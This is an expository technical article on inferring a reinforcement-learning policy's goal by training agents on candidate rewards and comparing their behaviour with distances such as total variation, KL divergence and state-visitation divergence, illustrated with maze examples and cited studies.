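# Behavioural distance measures for inferring a policy's goal from agents trained on candidate rewards

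## How candidate rewards are tested by training agents on them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment. The agent adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, usually stored in the weights of a neural network. The weights contain no readable statement of a goal, but many policies behave as if they had one, and it is not always the goal the designers rewarded. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects, where training had not settled which one to choose. The agents' choices were still orderly enough that scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted, for 89.73% of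 the held-out pairs, which object an agent would reach more often.

One way to infer the goal of a policy (the target policy) is to guess reward functions that might explain its behaviour. A researcher trains new agents on each guess, called a candidate reward, and compares these candidate-trained agents with the target policy. The comparison uses a behavioural distance, a non-negative number that expresses how differently two policies behave. After enough guesses, the researcher takes the reward whose agents are closest to the target policy as the inferred goal. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the distance, because two reasonable distances can rank the same candidates differently.

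adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed something very near this: measure how directed a system is towards a goal by its distance to the set of policies that reinforcement learning yields when that goal is the reward. Comparing the system with the best possible policy would be simpler, but it would confuse aims with skill. The example in *Focus* is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that loses consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero. It would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo isn't trying to win.

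### A maze and some vocabulary

Brown and Young's maze, an eight-by-eight grid, is small enough to illustrate all the terms. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode also ends after 200 steps. An agent that reaches the cross in ten moves therefore gets a total reward of 0.1, while one that never reaches it gets −20.

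Formally this is a Markov decision process: a set of states (here the maze layout, the object and the agent's position), a set of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one episode, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$, and its probability under a policy is a plain product:

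$$p(\tau|\pi) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The version in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, has one more factor, for rewards that are themselves random.

Reinforcement learning starts with a network with random weights. The network plays episodes, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to more reward. Brown and Young used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for 3 million steps per training stage, with a new maze in every episode. The random seed determines the starting weights, the mazes and the sampled actions, so a second run on the same reward with a different seed produces a somewhat different agent.

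Now suppose the target is an agent with an unknown history that heads for red crosses. Three plausible candidate rewards are +1 at a red cross, +1 at a cross of any colour, and +1 at anything red.

### Rejection ABC

Statisticians have a formal version of guess-and-check. Bayesian inference gives each hypothesis a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) serves the cases where nobody can calculate the likelihood but anybody can simulate data. The original algorithm, rejection ABC, is a loop of a few lines in Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Rewritten for rewards, it runs:

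1. Draw a candidate reward $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Train an agent on $\theta$ with a fresh random seed.
3. Run the agent in the test mazes and record its behaviour $x$.
4. Compute the distance $\rho(x,y)$ between $x$ and the target's behaviour $y$.
5. Keep $\theta$ if $\rho(x,y) \le \varepsilon$, discard it otherwise, and start again.

The threshold is $\varepsilon$. The kept candidates, counting repeats, approximate the posterior, which is the probability of each goal given the data. If the loop kept "any cross" 60 times, "red cross" 30 times and "anything red" 10 times, the three goals would get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A softer variant keeps every candidate and gives more weight to those at a smaller distance.

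Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, introduced approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) to reinforcement learning, but used it to infer the environment rather than the reward. They drew simulators from a prior, ran the known policy in each, and kept those whose output resembled the real history. They also showed that the accepted samples follow the exact posterior if the threshold is zero and the comparison discards nothing relevant. Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, also infer the environment, and still describe the use of ABC in sequential decision-making as limited.

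*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016), a study in human-computer interaction, includes a training run in every simulation. It models a person looking for an item in an eight-item menu as an agent that is penalised for time. One unknown was how long the eye rests on each item. Changing this duration changes the penalties, so a new agent had to be trained for each guess. From click times alone, the researchers inferred a duration of 244 milliseconds, while earlier modellers had used 400 milliseconds, a value taken from the literature. The fitted model predicted an average search time of 0.93 seconds, close to the 0.92 seconds that users took. The model with the literature value predicted 1.49 seconds.

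### Why nobody can write the likelihood down

Given a policy, the probability of a trajectory is the product above. A candidate reward, however, does not determine a policy. It determines a distribution over policies, one for each way in which training might go:

$$p(\tau|\theta) = \int p(\tau|\pi)\,p(\pi|\theta)\,d\pi$$

There is no formula for $p(\pi|\theta)$, because the final network depends on millions of sampled actions, each of which changed the experience the network later learned from. But a researcher can sample from this distribution by training an agent on the candidate reward $\theta$, so a training run can be treated as a simulator.

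Work on inverse reinforcement learning, the general problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, often avoids the integral by assuming that the observed agent is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) makes that assumption and derives an exact likelihood. But when the observer has only summaries of the paths, the formula sums over every path that could have produced a summary, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

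One could in principle train several agents per candidate and average the probabilities they give to the target's trajectories. But each trajectory's probability is a product over its moves, so one unlikely move can make it very small. An agent that gives probability 0.9 to each of the target's twenty moves gives the whole trajectory about 0.12. If the agent passes one wall on the other side, and so gives that single move 0.001, the trajectory's probability drops to about 0.00014. The average then depends mostly on which runs happened to pass the wall on the same side as the target, which has little to do with crosses.

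ABC avoids the products but requires many training runs. Kelly and colleagues note that rejection wastes many simulations when the prior and posterior differ greatly, and here a thousand draws at Brown and Young's settings would take 3 billion steps. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues ruled out rejection ABC because training each menu agent took 20 million episodes and several hours. They used a variant that fits a statistical model to the distances already computed and next tries a value for which the model predicts a small distance. This saves many training runs when the unknown is a number, such as a duration in milliseconds, and nearby values give similar distances. But there are no values between goals such as "any cross" and "anything red", so for a short list of such goals, training several agents on each is probably the sensible choice.

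### What the distance has to do

The distance stands in for the likelihood, so the inference leaves out whatever the distance does. At a minimum, the distance should be zero when the behaviour is the same. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that if it is zero only when simulated and observed data are identical, the probability of a zero distance is the likelihood. But two finite batches of episodes from the same policy will rarely be identical, so a practical threshold has to be above zero.

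A useful distance must also grow when the goal changes, which is easy to get wrong. In a comment on adamShimi's post, Michele Campolo imagined a row of N states in which one action leads a step forward and another leads back to the start. One agent gets its reward at state k and another at state k+1, so their policies differ only at k, where one turns back and the other goes on. If the distance is the share of states in which the policies disagree, it is only 0.001 for a thousand states, although the agents pursue different goals. adamShimi replied that behaviour may not be enough to distinguish the two goals. But the agents end every trip in different places, so a distance that compares end points would distinguish them.

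The menu study had the same problem with real data. Its first distance compared search times averaged over all trials. The fitted model matched the average, but when the item was missing from the menu, it predicted search times several times longer than people's. The researchers then changed the distance to treat trials with and without the item separately.

The distance should also stay small when only incidental details change. If two routes to the cross are equally short, the reward favours neither, and agents trained from different seeds may take different routes. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues reran a published menu-search model three times, none of the runs reproduced the original's tendency to jump to the fifth item. They concluded that several strategies were probably almost equally good. Unfortunately, we don't know in advance which details are incidental. Keeping close to the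 walls is incidental if the goal is to reach the cross, but it is the main evidence if the reward penalises open squares.

Alex Flint, commenting on the same post as Campolo, thought it might be very difficult to find a distance that matches behavioural similarity, because flipping the sign of one crucial parameter in a network could turn purposeful behaviour into chaos. His example is a problem for comparing weights, and comparing what the policies do avoids it. His broader doubt still applies, because "what the policies do" can mean many things.

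The computation needed to test agents also matters, though less than the computation needed to train them. Brown and Young had 298 agents, and measuring one agent's preferences took 27,600 episodes, 100 for each of 276 pairs of objects.

### Total variation and KL divergence

Two measures of the difference between probability distributions appear in almost every behavioural distance. For example, at a fork in the maze, the target might go left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1 (distribution p), while an agent trained on a candidate reward goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4 (distribution q).

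Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$$

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For two deterministic policies, the distance at each state is 0 if their actions match and 1 if they differ, so its average over the states is the share of states in which the actions differ, as in Campolo's example.

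Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, with p supplying the weights:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence to about 0.31. Because it is not symmetric, KL divergence is not a metric, and anyone who uses it has to state the direction. It also has no upper limit. If the candidate-trained agent never goes right, $KL(p\|q)$ is infinite, while total variation is only 0.1. This matters with sampled data, because an outcome that happens to be missing from 100 episodes has an estimated probability of zero. Total variation never exceeds $\sqrt{KL/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the reverse is not true.

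Both measures apply to any distribution, such as those over actions at a fork, squares visited, or final outcomes. Brown and Young use KL divergence on outcomes, comparing the predicted and observed frequencies of reaching one object first, reaching the other first, or running out of time.

### Querying a policy and watching it

Researchers can train and inspect as many agents on candidate rewards as their budget allows. They may have much more limited access to the target policy, and that access determines which distances they can compute.

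In the most favourable case, the investigator has the target's weights, or can at least submit any state and read off the action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) likewise distinguishes between knowing the weights, which give the action distribution in any state, and observing from outside, which requires estimating the policy. Its method makes that estimate by training clones on the observed behaviour. With query access, the investigator can compute the exact total variation distance or KL divergence between the target's action distribution and a trained agent's in each state, including states the target would never reach by itself. Anyone who can query a policy can usually also run it in a simulator, and so can collect the same data as an outside observer.

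An observer who can only watch a policy act has its trajectories, and can estimate the visitation distribution by counting the time spent in each state. Trajectories also yield summary statistics, such as episode length or the object reached, and they can be fed to a network that turns behaviour into a policy embedding, a vector that can be compared with others. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski treat the case in which only summaries are available, such as the duration of a commute without its route.

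Agreement on actions suffers most from the loss of query access. The observer sees one sampled action per visit, only in states where the target chose to go, and in mazes that change every episode the same state hardly ever comes up twice. Total variation needs the target's probabilities and is out of reach without some estimate of them. KL divergence offers a way round. It splits into two parts:

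$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i \;-\; H(p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures the target's randomness, so it is the same for every candidate. The observer can estimate the remaining part by averaging the negative log probability that the candidate-trained agent gives to each action the target took. With enough observations, this average ranks the candidates in the same order as the full divergence would, at least over the states the target visits.

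### Why a perfect match never singles out one reward

Different rewards can produce identical behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. *IR³* (2026), a method for recovering the rewards that shaped a language model, accepts this and does not aim to recover the exact training reward. Joe Collman raised a more awkward case in a comment on adamShimi's post. A system that only ever fetches bananas also fits the goal "fetch bananas or beat me at chess". A behavioural distance of zero therefore supports a set of rewards rather than a single one.

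*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same optimal policies throughout training. For example, if every training maze contains a red cross and nothing else, "+1 at a red cross" and "+1 at any cross" always give the same reward. Training on either one with the same seed then produces the same network, so no distance can separate the candidates afterwards, even in test mazes with a blue cross. To distinguish them, the researcher has to train the candidate agents in mazes where the two rewards differ.

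## Agreement on individual actions

The most direct way to compare two policies is to put both in the same state, compare the actions they choose, and average the differences over many states:

$$D_q(\pi_T,\pi_C)=\sum_s q(s)\; d\big(\pi_T(\cdot|s),\,\pi_C(\cdot|s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the target policy, $\pi_C$ is a candidate-trained agent, $d$ is a distance between two action distributions, and the state weighting $q$ is the distribution over states used for the average. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines action-based measures this way, as does *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which adds that $q$ should cover the states of interest. Choosing such a $q$ is difficult. For deterministic policies, the choice of $d$ hardly affects how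 the candidates rank, but changing $q$ can raise a distance from 0.02 to 0.98.

### Four distances between action distributions

At the fork in the maze described earlier, the target policy goes left with probability 0.9, and an agent trained on a candidate reward goes left with probability 0.6. Let $p$ be the target's action probabilities in a given state, $c$ the agent's, and $m$ their average.

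| Distance | Formula for one state | At the fork | When two deterministic policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | 1 if the most probable actions differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\sum_i \lvert p_i-c_i\rvert$ | 0.3 | 1 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/c_i)$ | 0.23 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12 KL(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12 KL(c\,\Vert\,m)$ | 0.063 | $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ |

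The match rate is one minus the average mismatch. It is easy to explain, but it does not distinguish a policy that goes left with probability 0.9 from one that does so with probability 0.6, since left is the more likely action under both. One could compare sampled actions instead, but this can rank an agent that exaggerates the target's preference above an exact copy of the target. If the target goes left with probability 0.9, an agent that always goes left matches it with probability 0.9, while a copy matches it with probability 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²).

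The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each policy's action distribution with the average of the two, $m$. It never exceeds ln 2, because $m$ gives every action at least half the probability that either policy gives it.

If actions are continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, exact matches almost never occur, so the distance has to reflect how far apart two actions are. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one set of sampled actions has to move to coincide with another. The researchers queried the demonstrator 200 times in each of 576 states and drew 100 actions per state from each policy under test. They also computed the score a perfect copy of the demonstrator would get with 100 draws. This baseline is worth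 copying because finite samples differ a little even when the policies are identical.

### KL divergence as maximum likelihood

Averaged over the states the target visits, KL divergence from the target to an agent ranks agents by the average negative log probability they give to the target's actions. The smallest divergence therefore belongs to the agent under which the target's recorded actions are most likely. Training a policy by this criterion is called behavioural cloning, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) still introduces imitation learning with this equivalence. It extends to whole trajectories:

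$$\ln p(\tau|\pi_C)=\sum_t \ln \pi_C(a_t|s_t)+\Big[\ln p(s_0)+\sum_t \ln P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The bracket depends only on the environment, so it is the same for every candidate.

Because of the equivalence, the average shares the weakness of trajectory likelihoods that one unlikely move can outweigh all the others. If an agent assigns zero probability to even one of the target's moves, as a deterministic agent does whenever it disagrees with the target, the average is infinite, however well the other moves match.

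The usual fix is smoothing, which mixes a little randomness into each agent so that no action has a probability below some floor. For deterministic agents the floor doesn't affect the ranking, because every disagreement adds the same amount, 4.6 with a floor of 0.01 or 9.2 with a floor of 0.0001. For agents that act partly at random, the floor can change the ranking. Suppose agent A gives probability 0.95 to nineteen of the target's moves and the floor to the twentieth, while agent B gives 0.7 to all twenty. B's average negative log-probability is 0.36, while A's is 0.28 with the higher floor and 0.51 with the lower one. A therefore ranks first with the higher floor and B with the lower one, even though the floor is unrelated to any agent's goal.

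Fu and colleagues show that these distances distinguish poorly between deterministic policies. They drew several shortest routes across a five-by-five grid, including two along the diagonal and one along the edge. A person would call the two diagonal routes similar. KL divergence was infinite both between the diagonal routes and between a diagonal route and the edge route, and one version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence was ln 2 for both pairs. Another version gave 1/2 for the two diagonal routes and 1/8 for a diagonal route and the edge route, wrongly placing the similar routes further apart. This is probably because the diagonal routes repeatedly meet and then take different actions, while the edge route leaves the diagonal once and meets it again only at the end.

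Reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes which disagreements it penalises heavily. Suppose the target passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, and a candidate-trained agent always passes on the left. The divergence from target to agent is infinite, but the reverse divergence, from agent to target, is ln 2. A training run may settle on one of two equally good routes, so the reverse direction is less sensitive to this kind of training noise. However, computing it requires the target's action probabilities, and therefore query access to the target. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argued for the reverse direction in imitation learning when demonstrations show several distinct ways to do a task. They found that behavioural cloning often interpolated between these ways, which would steer an agent into an obstacle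 that the demonstrations pass on either side.

### Which states to average over

Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, built five-by-five grids to show where action distances mislead. For each pair of deterministic policies, they added up the differences in action probabilities over every square that was not a wall. In one grid, the two policies differ at a doorway, where a single action decides whether the agent gets to the other side. One policy never gets there, but the action distance between them is small.

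The measured disagreement between two policies depends on how states are weighted. Suppose a maze has 50 open squares and a doorway. The target goes through the doorway and reaches a red cross in ten moves. A candidate-trained agent would choose the same action as the target on every square except the one in front of the doorway. It reaches that square after four moves and then walks into the wall until the episode ends at step 200.

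| States in the average | Share of disagreement | What the average leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Those the target visits | 1/10 = 0.10 | What the agent does once it has left the target's path |
| Those the agent visits | 196/200 = 0.98 | Everything beyond the point where the agent gets stuck |
| An equal mixture of both | 0.54 | States that neither policy visits |
| All 50 squares equally | 1/50 = 0.02 | How often either policy is there |

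The target's own states are the easiest to use, since they require only a record of its trajectories. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) shows what this choice can miss. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 human demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket. He measured how far each policy's actions differed from those in 25 further demonstrations, and compared this error with the results of 930 runs on a real robot arm.

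With 200 demonstrations, the policies with lower action errors did worse on the arm (a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success). The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, and in 96% of its runs the arm never left its resting position. The human always moved in the demonstrations, so an average over demonstrated states could not capture the most common failure, in which the arm never starts. Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because Cowling compared some policies over 100 future steps and others over 24. But two policies with the same 50-step horizon and nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11) succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs. Almost all of that gap came from runs in which the arm never started.

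When the arm did start, action error was informative. For the policy SmolVLA, action error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success among the runs that started, but a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started. Cowling measured success at one task rather than similarity of goals, but the same problem applies when comparing goals. If an agent trained on a candidate reward leaves the target's path early, the average omits what it does next, which may be the best evidence of its goal.

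Averaging over the agent's states fixes this if the investigator can query the target there. The imitation learning algorithm DAgger takes the same approach, letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as an attempt to do well on the learner's own distribution of states, whereas supervised learning uses only the expert's. For goal inference, however, this approach makes the distances harder to compare, because each candidate is judged on different states. The queries may also put the target in situations it never met in training, where its actions may reveal little about its goal.

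An equal mixture of states from the two policies covers both paths and gives the same result whichever policy is the target. But the mixture still depends on the candidate, and it requires rollouts of every agent.

A fixed set of states avoids both problems. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, used one to find out which known algorithm a trained Transformer most resembles when it chooses which tools to consult before answering a question. Their problem is similar to this one, with candidate algorithms in place of agents trained on candidate rewards. They searched for interaction histories on which the candidates disagree strongly, because ordinary rollouts may miss these disagreements. They fixed the set before examining the Transformer, and scored each candidate by weighted total variation.

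They also proved when the nearest candidate is unique. Let every pair of candidates be at least $\Delta$ apart on the chosen set, and let the trained policy be within $\epsilon$ of one of them. By the triangle inequality, every other candidate is at least $\Delta-\epsilon$ away, so the nearest one is unique if

$$\Delta > 2\epsilon$$

If each measured distance may be off by up to $\zeta$, the condition becomes $\Delta > 2\epsilon+2\zeta$. If the candidates are 0.3 apart and the target is within 0.1 of one of them, $\zeta$ must be below 0.05.

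The proof works for total variation but not for KL divergence, which does not obey the triangle inequality. It also assumes one policy per candidate reward, but training on the same reward produces a different agent for every random seed. Two agents trained on the same reward may be further apart than two trained on different rewards. The theorem then identifies the nearest training run, which may have used the wrong reward.

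### States nobody reaches and actions that do nothing

In another of Kanervisto and colleagues' grids, the two policies behave identically on every square they can reach and differ only on squares that neither can reach. Their action distance is still high because it includes every square. Any weighting by visits fixes this case, because it gives unreachable squares a weight of zero.

This may be too simple for goal inference. With query access, an investigator can place the target agent on a square it would never reach and see where it heads. If similar squares came up in training, its choice there could be good evidence about its goal. For example, the maze in Brown and Young's setup changes every episode, so a square behind a wall in one maze resembles a reachable square in another. If nothing similar came up, the choice depends on how the network happens to generalise, and even agents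 trained on the same reward will probably choose differently there.

Random environments are harder to deal with. Kanervisto and colleagues gradually made the outcomes of moves more random, until both policies wandered in much the same way whatever they chose. The action distance between them was still large. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison and also found that the action distance stayed the same as the randomness grew. They suggested that putting most of the weight on a few key states might help, but noted that the action distributions alone are not enough to identify those states. In a fully random environment no weighting would help, because the policies choose different actions in every state and none of these choices has any effect.

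Kanervisto and colleagues conclude that action-based measures can't be relied on as a general description of behaviour. But the measures' insensitivity to randomness is sometimes an advantage for inferring goals. Two agents on slippery ground, one always pushing north and the other always pushing south, may end up in the same places despite having opposite goals, and only their actions would reveal the difference. Actions are better evidence of a goal the more they affected the reward during training. If pushing north brought even slightly more reward, training would tend to favour it, but if the ground was so slippery that pushing made no difference, the direction was left to chance.

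Fu and colleagues give an example from a football simulator in which one player stays in the backfield while teammates attack, taking arbitrary actions that have no effect on the game. Suppose this player always stands still in one team and picks at random among ten actions in another, and the attackers play identically in both. The total variation distance between the two teams' joint actions is then 0.9 in every state where the player is idle. Comparing the teams only in the states they visit doesn't remove this difference, because the idle player is on the pitch in all of them.

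The idle player adds noise to every comparison in goal inference. No plausible football reward depends on that player's actions, so they vary between training runs, and the nearest candidate may be the one whose idle player happens to act like the target's. Fu and colleagues mention that idle actions could be excluded by changing the task's reward, though this takes work specific to each environment. Someone inferring a goal can't change the reward, because it is the hypothesis being tested. They could leave the idle player out of the comparison, but they would have to know beforehand that the player is idle.

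The same difficulty affects agents that operate apps and websites. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that several clicks may be correct on a given screen, but the data include only the one a demonstrator made. Scoring agents by how often they match that click counts the other correct clicks as errors, which the paper identifies as one reason such scores are poor predictors of success in live use. The scores became better predictors when a KL penalty during training kept the agent near a reference policy. Agents trained on candidate rewards start from scratch, so nothing comparable keeps them near the target policy.

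### Weighting disagreements by their cost

The doorway and the idle footballer suggest weighting each disagreement by how much it costs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this to turn neural networks into decision trees that a computer can check. Their loss in state $s$ is

$$\ell(s)=V^{T}(s)-Q^{T}(s,\pi_C(s))$$

where $V^{T}(s)$ is the total reward the original network (here, the target) can expect from $s$ onwards, and $Q^{T}(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then continues as usual. A harmless disagreement has a loss of zero. In a critical state, where one wrong action forfeits all later reward, the loss is large.

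In one constructed example, selecting by mismatch rate gives the wrong policy. Over an episode of $T$ steps, one policy differs from the original on only about one step and earns no reward. Another differs on a fixed share of the steps and earns $T-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1. The first has the lower mismatch rate, but the second has the lower value-weighted loss.

The performance difference lemma gives this weighting an exact meaning. The losses, added up along the second policy's path, equal the difference in total reward between the two policies. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives the lemma the other way round, with the expert's states and the learner's Q-function. In the maze with the doorway, with Brown and Young's +1 for the cross and −0.1 for every other step, the target earns 0.1 and the stuck agent −20, a gap of 20.1. On the target's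 path, the two disagree only in front of the doorway. Stepping through would earn the agent 0.5 over the remaining six moves, while walking into the wall earns it −19.6 over the remaining 196. This one disagreement, which made up 2% or 10% of a plain average, accounts for the whole gap.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) weights imitation errors by how much a small deviation from the expert's action could reduce the learner's value. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) derives a bound in which a disagreement counts in proportion to how often the agent visits the state where it occurs.

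All these methods compute value under a known reward, but in goal inference the reward is unknown. If the candidate reward is used instead, the distance compares scores rather than behaviour. For agents trained on "any cross", each disagreement with the target would be weighted by the number of crosses it loses. By the performance difference lemma, these weighted disagreements add up to the target's score on the candidate reward minus the agent's score. This mixes differences in aims with differences in skill, as comparing AlphaGo with a perfect player does. The result also depends on the scale of the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere gives a perfect match with any target. If the agent scores higher than the target, the distance is negative.

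Another substitute is the target's confidence. When Bastani and colleagues had a network without a Q-function, they used the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. A disagreement then counts for more where the target gives one action a much higher probability than the others. This needs no reward, but how consistently a policy chooses an action only sometimes reflects how much the choice matters. If an idle footballer picks actions uniformly at random, disagreements with it would get no weight. If it has drifted into always pressing the same button, they would get a lot of weight, even though the button does nothing.

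If both agents' Q-functions are available, the investigator can use them to judge which disagreements matter. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a method for showing people how two agents differ, runs each agent for a few steps from a state where they disagree and compares the states they end up in. It values each end state by adding the two agents' estimates, each rescaled by its own maximum, and ranks a disagreement as important when both agents' estimates are high for one end state and low for the other. The paper warns that these estimates may be wrong.

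*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses similar runs to separate preference from ability. Suppose two agents rate a state about equally but disagree strongly on what to do there, and each then follows its own policy for a few steps. If one agent rates the state it reaches far higher than the other rates its own, the method attributes the disagreement to the other's lack of skill. An investigator of goals would like to draw this distinction, but a policy recovered as bare weights may come without a Q-function. A Q-function learned in training also already estimates future reward in every state, so an investigator who had the target's could probably learn more about its goal by studying those estimates than by computing distances.

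### The case for comparing actions

Despite these failures, action agreement has the advantage that, on the target's states or a fixed set, it needs no rollouts of the candidate-trained agents, only one pass through each network per state. Cowling needed about three minutes to score one of his simplest policies on roughly 19,500 camera frames, while each run on the arm took up to 30 seconds and required a reset by hand. The saving is smaller in a simulator, because training the agents takes far more computation than running them.

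A more important advantage of comparing individual actions is that it uses more of the information available from a target policy that can be queried. An episode in a maze may yield a single fact, such as which object the agent reached. Queries give the policy's full action distribution in any state the investigator chooses. They can show whether the agent takes one branch of a fork with probability 0.9 or 0.6, which would take many episodes to establish from outcomes.

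Close agreement also limits the difference in expected score, even when the reward is unknown. Wu and colleagues show that if two policies are within total variation $\epsilon$ of each other after every possible history, their expected scores differ by at most $BH\epsilon$ for any final score between 0 and $B$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With scores up to 1 and 200 steps, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 limits the difference to 0.2. (*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) similarly bounds how far the visited states can differ.) The guarantee requires close agreement everywhere, so it doesn't cover the doorway maze, where the two policies disagree completely in one state. That disagreement is easy to miss in an average over states but is visible in the maximum.

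Kanervisto and colleagues used a maximum of this kind in the one test where an action distance beat their own state-based measures. The test concerned trust regions, which limit how much a policy may change in one round of training. At each point on a grid, the agent had five moves: one correct move that earned +1, two that sent it back to the start, and two that did nothing. The researchers turned off PPO's usual limit and instead stopped each round of updates when a chosen distance between the old and new policies passed a threshold. Over 50 repetitions, limiting the largest total variation in any state worked best, and the limits based on visited states did better than no limit.

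They had designed the grid to resemble the doorway problem, so the result only modestly supports comparing actions. Every correct move earned its reward at once, and the agent ignored later rewards, so a measure of single actions suited the task. Standard PPO scored notably higher than all the variants, partly because it made 640 updates per round and the variants made at most 100. The test also shows which limit keeps training stable, not whether two policies have the same goal.

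In 2022, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in the same kind of grid, and a limit on action differences again did best. In their other test, they gave a search algorithm a bonus for finding policies unlike its earlier ones, in an environment with misleading rewards. The most useful distance in that test compared the states that each policy's actions lead to.

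## Divergence between the states that two agents visit

Two policies can choose the same action in almost every state and still end up in different places, like the agent that gets stuck in front of a doorway. A distance based on visited states measures that difference directly. It compares the policies' visitation distributions, which for a policy $\pi$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ are

$$d_\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad \rho_\pi(s,a)=d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$$

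The first is a distribution over states and the second over state-action pairs. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the starting state gets a weight of 0.01, and the state a hundred steps later about 0.004.

Other definitions leave out the discount. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) averages state visits over the steps of an episode, while *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses the long-run share of time spent in each state, which suits agents that never stop.

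The choice between a plain average and a discounted sum matters when an episode ends at the goal. Suppose a red cross and a blue cross lie side by side, and two agents take the same path until the tenth move, when one steps onto the red cross and the other onto the blue. In a plain average over the eleven states of each episode, the total variation between them is 1/11, or 0.09. The discounted sum covers infinitely many steps, so it needs a convention for what follows the last move. If the agent counts as staying on the object it reached, that object gets a weight of $\gamma^{10}=0.90$, so the total variation is also 0.90. The larger figure is usually more useful for inferring goals, because the last square is the best evidence of the agent's goal.

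### States alone, or states with actions

Anyone who has the state-action distribution can work out the policy by dividing:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho_\pi(s,a')}$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this division as the standard way to turn an optimal distribution into an optimal policy. The division fails in states the policy never reaches, because the denominator is zero there. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the textbook theorem with this exception, allowing any actions in those states. Two memoryless policies with the same state-action distribution therefore behave identically in every state they reach.

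The state distribution carries less information than the actions, because two policies can act very differently and still have the same state distribution. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) constructs an environment in which every action has the same effect. In one state, one policy picks the first of two actions with probability 1/4, and the other policy picks it with probability 3/4. The total variation between their actions there is 0.5, but both policies visit each state with the same frequency.

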